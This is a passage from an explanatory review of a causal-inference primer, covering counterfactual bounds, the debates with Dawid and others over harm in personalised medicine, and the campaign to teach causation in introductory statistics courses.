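According to the experiment, 14 in 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug, which is 28 of the 2,000 people in the survey. The 28 people in the survey who avoided the drug and died account for all of those deaths. So none of the drug users would have died without it, and the drug must have caused both deaths among them.

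This certainty depends on ignoring sampling error, as Pearl and colleagues say they do. If 15 people had died in the experiment's untreated group instead of 14, the lower bound would have fallen from 1 to 0 while the upper bound stayed at 1, so the data would not have narrowed the range of possible probabilities for Mr A at all. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of one death. The argument also requires both studies to sample the same population. If the drug can never prevent a death, the lower bound is the exact value of PN, but the estimate is just as sensitive to chance.

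Tian and Pearl use the same data for a decision about the future. Mr B has survived without the drug and wonders whether to start taking it. If everyone in the survey took it, 32 people would die. These would be the two users who did die and 30 of the 1,000 people who avoided it. Only 28 of those 1,000 died without the drug, so at least two of the 30 must come from the 972 who survived, and all 30 could. Mr B's risk of dying if he takes the drug is therefore between 2/972 and 30/972, or 0.2% and 3.1%.

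Question 4.5.1 is about how likely it is that irradiation was necessary for a cancer patient's remission. Readers can't calculate the bounds on this probability because the question omits the proportion of patients who chose irradiation. Depending on that proportion, the lower bound could be anywhere from 13% to 100%.

### Can anyone test such claims?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks causal inference should do without counterfactuals. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the modelling assumptions behind it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% with a drug and 50% without it. The drug may do nothing, or half of the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. Randomised trials would give the same recovery rates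 in both cases. Yet for a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability of necessity is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

In a comment later reposted on the website AIWS, Pearl replied that counterfactual, graphical and structural methods had turned causality into a mathematical theory that could solve problems once regarded as metaphysical. This appeal to results does not show which account of the drug is true. The Primer answers more directly that counterfactuals follow from equations describing how variables get their values, so evidence about those mechanisms is also evidence about the counterfactuals. That works for Joe if we know his equations are right, but averages from experiments can't establish that homework helps every student equally.

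Dawid's objection applies more strongly to the probability of necessity than to the effect on enrollees. Although the effect on enrollees is a counterfactual, researchers could test it by randomising among people who apply for training. They cannot test the probability of necessity this way, because it depends on two outcomes for the same person, and each person can have only one. The bounds are a reasonable compromise because they do not require choosing between the two accounts of the drug, though they still assume that each patient has a definite outcome under each treatment.

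More recent argument concerns medical decisions. Scott Mueller and Pearl proposed combining trials with survey data to work out how many patients a treatment saves and how many it kills. In their example, 49% of men survive with a drug in a trial and 21% survive without it. Outside the trial, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% survive both among those who take it and among those who decline. The men who choose the drug and survive are therefore 49% of all men. The trial shows that only 49% would survive if every man took the drug, so every man who declined it would have died on it. By the same reasoning, every man who chose it would have died without it. The drug would therefore save the 49% who chose it and survived, and kill the 21% who declined it and survived. Women have nearly the same trial results, but their survey data imply that the drug kills none of them.

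Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called this approach "dangerously misguided" and defended standard decision theory, which compares the expected results of each treatment. If the doctor knows nothing else about a man, the doctor should give him the drug because 49% is better than 21%.

That advice wastes useful information, but a doctor can use the information without counting how many patients the drug saves and kills. In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that Mueller and Pearl's comparison was unfair because it used the survey data only in the counterfactual analysis. In the example, men who want the drug have a 70% chance of surviving with it and none without it, and for men who don't want it the chances are reversed. A doctor who asks patients what they would choose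 can follow standard decision theory and get the right answer. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always give the same answer about harm when they use the same information. This is a strong reply to the claim that doctors need counterfactuals to detect harm.

The book leaves open whether a death that a treatment causes should count for more than a death that it fails to prevent. Many doctors think it should, in the spirit of "do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, warn that policies chosen by the counterfactual approach will generally lead to more deaths. Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrated the problem in 2025 with a choice between two games of Russian roulette, one with a one in six chance of death and the other with a one in seven chance. Suppose that a decision rule gives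 the riskier game a full point for sparing a player whom the safer game would have killed, but gives the safer game only half a point for the reverse. If the two games are independent, the rule picks the riskier one.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend such rules by proving that they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if preferences cover all potential outcomes, not just the one that occurs. They also use the roulette numbers in a courtroom example, where 83% of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 86% if the judge imposed cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of people and causes it for 12%. A judge who gives twice as much weight to causing a rearrest as to preventing one could sensibly prefer release.

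The rules are coherent but difficult to apply. Assuming independence is natural for two separate games of roulette, but doubtful for two possible futures of the same person. If bail never causes a rearrest, it prevents one for 2.4% of people, and the same judge should impose it. Koch and colleagues accept that data generally cannot identify the average value of such a rule, unless that value depends only on the separate outcome probabilities for each option. The judge could not determine which assumption was right from an experiment that measured rearrest rates. Dawid raised this difficulty in 2000.

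## The push to teach causation in statistics courses

The Primer's preface is an argument for changing what beginners learn. Pearl and colleagues write that causal questions invariably motivate statisticians. Their examples include how well a treatment prevents a disease and whether hiring records can prove sex discrimination. Yet introductory courses teach students to describe data and say little about the process that produced them. The preface connects this habit with Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1922 that the object of statistical methods is "the reduction of data". The argument rests on four claims:

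- Most of the questions people bring to data are causal.
- The traditional language of statistics cannot express those questions.
- Introductory textbooks offer little on causation beyond a warning about correlation and the randomised experiment.
- The new tools are simple enough for beginners.

### How well the argument holds up

The preface counts the papers at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual conference, that had "cause" or "causal" in the title. There were only 13 in 2003 and more than 100 in 2014. Interest among researchers clearly grew, but the preface doesn't give the total number of papers, so the count can't show what share of statistical work is causal. The preface also doesn't count the questions people ask. Pearl claimed in a remark quoted in Amstat News' *2014 Causality in Statistics Education Prize Winners Announced* that "most customers of statistics ask causal,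 not associational, questions". Many customers ask other kinds of questions, though. A pollster wants to know how many people hold an opinion, and an insurer can predict claims without knowing what causes them. The case for reform doesn't require causal questions to be the majority, because a course should cover them if they are common.

The claim about language is true if "traditional" means probability alone, because both drug stories fit the same probabilities but call for different decisions. But statisticians have long had another language. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman analysed field experiments by imagining the yield that each plot would give under each treatment, and in the 1970s Rubin extended these potential outcomes to observational studies. The preface mentions this framework only near its end, as something that "some experimentalists are pursuing". Statisticians can use it to express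 a causal question as Y₁ − Y₀ without drawing a diagram, and Chapter 4 of the Primer uses the same symbols.

Pearl repeated his picture of statistics in *The Book of Why* (2018), a popular book he wrote with the science writer Dana Mackenzie, which says that statistics became a "model-blind data reduction enterprise". The statistician Andrew Gelman objected strongly in his review, *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*. He wrote that statisticians use models all the time and that their textbooks are full of them. He added that statisticians already had ways to apply a study's results to a different population, which Pearl and Mackenzie describe as hopeless before the new methods.

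In the reply that Gelman quotes, Pearl asked whether anyone can make progress on applied causal problems without dealing with identification, and said that Gelman wanted to move identification to separate books. Gelman denied this. He considers identification necessary, and his textbook with Jennifer Hill has three chapters on causal inference.

Pearl and Gelman disagree partly because they mean different things by "model". Gelman is right that statisticians were modelling, and often answering causal questions, long before Pearl's diagrams. But a statistical model can leave the causal question open, as Pearl says, because a regression can describe how variables vary together without specifying which affects which. Gelman accepts much of Pearl's point, since he thinks typical presentations of statistics explain how to get an answer from given assumptions but neglect where the assumptions come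 from.

The complaint about textbooks has the most support. According to the preface, most statistics books do not even have "causal" or "causation" in the index. Cummiskey and colleagues (2020), who teach introductory statistics, agree in *Causal Inference in Introductory Statistics Courses* that beginners rarely hear about causality except in the usual warning that correlation does not imply causation and in the special case of randomised experiments. Robert Hayden, who had taught statistics for 20 years, wrote in his 2016 review of the Primer for the Mathematical Association of America that most textbooks repeat the warning but fewer explain when it applies. These are experienced teachers' judgements rather than counts of textbooks. The preface's claim that such books give readers "no basis" for understanding how statistics addresses causality goes too far, though, because random assignment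 is a basis, even if it doesn't help a student who has only survey data.

### Is it simple enough for beginners?

In 2014 Pearl hoped to convince every statistics instructor that "causation is easy (It is!)", but Hayden's review of the Primer suggests otherwise. Hayden thought the book's verbal explanations were well written but too thin for anyone to use the techniques, and that the text after them soon became very mathematical. He listed a year of introductory statistics, a course in mathematical statistics (which requires multivariable calculus) and some graph theory as reasonable preparation. That would exclude beginners and most social scientists. He considered the book valuable for readers with this background because it collects material scattered through research journals.

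Hayden's list suits Chapter 4 better than the start of the book. The drug example needs only percentages, and the adjustment formula is a weighted average, but the Primer moves quickly from there to d-separation and bounds on counterfactual probabilities. A more favourable notice in Mathematical Reviews in April 2017, which booksellers quote in advertisements, said that all introductory courses should discuss the basic ideas of causal inference and that the Primer could be a useful companion to lectures. Both reviewers could be right, since a lecturer can supply the steps that a beginner reading alone would miss.

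Reviewing the Primer in *Review of Causal Inference in Statistics*, Markus (2017) told users of structural equation models that Pearl's work had had a "tremendous influence" on the theory and practice of causal inference. In 2020 Alexander Tsodikov reviewed the book for the *International Statistical Review* and Lawrence Stone reviewed it for the International Society of Information Fusion. Pearl told the website StatisticsViews in 2016 that in theory every student should read it, but that in practice only the curious ones would, and that ordinary instructors would hesitate to teach it.

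Drawing a correct diagram may be harder than learning the rules for reading one. In one exercise, 66 students drew a causal diagram, and 92% gave at least one variable the wrong role. They misclassified only 3% of confounders but about half of the mediators, the variables that carry part of the treatment's effect, as blood pressure does in the second drug story.

### Diagrams or potential outcomes

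A teacher who wants to cover causation must still choose a framework for it. The economist Guido Imbens argued in a 2020 article for the *Journal of Economic Literature* that potential outcomes suit most work in economics better than diagrams do. One reason is that economists often rely on assumptions that an ordinary diagram does not show.

Suppose a government offers training to randomly chosen people. The offer raises the share who train from 20% to 60%, and the share who find work from 50% to 54%. Suppose too that the offer affects employment only through training and never deters anyone who would otherwise have trained. The offer then made 40% of people train, and they account for the whole gain of four percentage points, so training raised their employment rate by 4/0.4 = 10 points. A diagram can show that the offer affects training, but not that it never deters anyone. That assumption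 compares what the same person would do with and without the offer. The Primer can express it too, but only with the counterfactual notation of Chapter 4.

Diagrams are better than potential outcomes notation for deciding what to adjust for. The usual assumption in that notation is that Y₁ and Y₀ are independent of treatment among people with the same values of Z. Few beginners could say whether this holds for the nurse's lollipops, but they can find out by tracing the paths in a diagram. Even Gelman, who doesn't see the point of Pearl's approach for his own work, accepts that it may be the best one for many people.

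Pearl has played down the conflict between the two languages. In *Summer-end Greeting from the UCLA Causality Blog* (2016) he called disagreements "merely linguistic realignments within a unified framework". If so, teachers can choose whichever language makes a given problem easier. *Demystifying causal inference*, by two economics teachers, suggests using potential outcomes and causal graphs together, although it treats this part of its recipe as optional. Using both seems sensible for a full course on causal inference. Diagrams have an advantage in an introductory course with a week to spare, because students can use them before they know any probability.

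### Pearl's campaign

Pearl's efforts to change statistics teaching began before the Primer. In November 2012 the American Statistical Association (ASA) announced in Amstat News a prize of $5,000 a year for teaching basic causal inference in introductory courses. Pearl paid for it with part of his Turing Award money. He explained why in a 2013 StatisticsViews interview, *This is a once-in-a-lifetime chance you have to shape a field*. Causal inference requires students to think about reality first and data second, he said, which is much harder once standard courses have taught them to start with the data. The change had taken him ten years. His experience is a good reason to teach causation early, but it also suggests that many instructors will find the subject difficult.

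Amstat News' *2016 Causality in Statistics Education Prize Awarded* (2016) and *2017 Causality in Statistics Award Winner Announced* (2017) describe the first five rounds.

| Year | Winners | Winning material | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Felix Elwert | Two-day course on causal diagrams | $5,000 |
| 2014 | Maya Petersen and Laura Balzer | Course at Berkeley, with computer labs | $10,000 |
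| 2015 | Tyler VanderWeele | Book on mediation and interaction | $10,000 |
| 2016 | Onyebuchi Arah and Arvid Sjölander | Graduate course; short courses for doctoral students and doctors | $5,000 each |
| 2017 | Ilya Shpitser | Master's-level course | $5,000 |

Microsoft Research paid for the increase in 2014, and Google later contributed. The judges wanted material that taught students to state a causal question and its assumptions mathematically, work out whether data could answer it, and test the assumptions where possible. They received only four nominations in 2014. Although the prize was for introductory teaching, much of the winning material was for graduate students, so the awards are weak evidence that beginners can learn the subject easily. The prize still existed in March 2025, when STATtr@k (2025), an ASA website for students and recent graduates, invited nominations for a $5,000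 award.

*The Book of Why* took the campaign to the general public. UCLA Samueli's *Judea Pearl* lists a second edition from 2025. Gelman had complaints about the book, but he thought its examples were great and that it could give outsiders a valuable general picture of causal reasoning.

The book arranges questions on a "ladder of causation" with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Observational data alone cannot answer questions on the upper two rungs, and in 2018 Pearl and Mackenzie argued that machine learning was stuck on the lowest. Pearl reconsidered because of language models. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he told Mackenzie (2023) that the restrictions "do not hold anymore", because these models learn from text, which can contain knowledge about interventions and counterfactuals. After some prompting, ChatGPT had correctly explained to him why a prisoner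 would still have died if one of two riflemen had not fired. He maintained, however, that it had no causal model and could not transfer the answer to a similar problem about inoculations. In *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a January episode of Sam Harris's podcast, he argued that more data and computing power would not produce human-level general intelligence. *Scaling won't get you to AGI* (2026), a blog post from February, relays his example of hospitals, where language models learn from what doctors write about treatments and never receive the raw data. This may explain where much of their causal knowledge comes from, but it does not limit what they can do with it. A system that can run experiments can also learn about interventions directly, and Pearl accepted in 2023 that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, provides some knowledge of this kind.

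### What has changed in teaching

Courses on causal inference have become more common. Ding (2023) writes in *A First Course in Causal Inference* that very few statistics programmes offered one when he was a doctoral student about ten years earlier, and that many leading statisticians distrusted the subject. He credits the change to the use of causal inference in medicine, social science and technology companies. At Berkeley he taught undergraduates and graduates together, giving them the same lectures but different homework. The undergraduates had to know basic probability, statistics and regression already, so they could not take the course as their first in statistics.

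The Primer has had little visible influence on Ding's course. He bases his book on potential outcomes and spends a month on randomised experiments, which disappointed some students. His preface praises nine other books on causal inference but does not mention the Primer, even though Jewell also taught at Berkeley. One of the 12 papers he assigned to graduate students is by Pearl, but it dates from 1995. The push to teach causation was already growing when the Primer appeared. Petersen and Balzer's course at Berkeley predates it, as does the rise in conference papers that its preface reports. Ding's reading list doesn't show how much influence the Primer has had elsewhere, and Cummiskey and colleagues cite it several times when they explain causal diagrams to instructors.

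Their article shows how a teacher might fit diagrams into an ordinary introductory course. Students draw the diagrams informally from the start and learn the rules after they have met confounding. In the main activity they study smoking and lung function, using data on 654 people aged 3 to 19 from East Boston in the 1970s. They have to suggest confounders before they analyse the data. Age is an obvious one, because older children have bigger lungs and are more likely to smoke. Students can then adjust with multiple regression or, in a simpler course, by splitting the data into groups.

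Cummiskey and colleagues simplify the definition of a collider to an effect of both the treatment and the outcome. By that definition, the lollipop in the Primer's trial is not a collider, because neither the drug nor recovery affects who receives one. Students taught this definition would learn to avoid some harmful adjustments but would not recognise M-bias.

Lübke (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a webinar for statistics teachers, uses simulated data, which let students compare an estimate with a known true effect. In one example, looks and kindness are independent, but both make a person more likely to get a date. Among people who get a date, the less attractive ones tend to be kinder, because something other than looks must have got them the date. Forney and Mueller's *Causal Inference in AI Education* offers lessons on association, intervention and counterfactuals for high-school and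 college AI courses.

Official guidance has moved more slowly. The American Statistical Association's (ASA) main guidelines for introductory courses are the GAISE College Report, and Amstat News' *2026 Guidelines for Assessment and Instruction in Statistics and Data Science Education* (2026) announced a new version for autumn 2026. None of the new version's ten recommendations is about causation, though one is to "encourage multivariable thinking", which the ASA's *Recommendations for Introductory Statistics and Introductory Data Science* explain partly as having students think of possible confounders. In *Recommendation 5*, McConville, Baumer and colleagues suggest an example of Simpson's paradox as a first step, but their first steps do not include drawing a causal diagram. Students could therefore see an association reverse without learning how to decide whether to rely on the combined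 data or the subgroups.

A study of a teaching unit at the University of Minnesota suggests this is a real risk. Students became better at reasoning with several variables, at least when the tasks involved no more than three. By the end, most still did not know whether their data justified causal claims. The study did not compare them with students who had learned causal diagrams, so it cannot show that diagrams would have helped.

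The epidemiologist Sander Greenland would teach causal logic before probability. He argues that statistics needs realistic causal models of how data arise, even when the goal is only description. A pollster who treats a sample as random, for example, is assuming that people's opinions did not affect whether they took part. Arah's prizewinning course at UCLA, "Logic, Causation, and Probability", begins with deductive logic and then gives students practice with diagrams, potential outcomes and real data. It is a ten-week course for graduate students, so it does not show whether Greenland's order would work for beginners.
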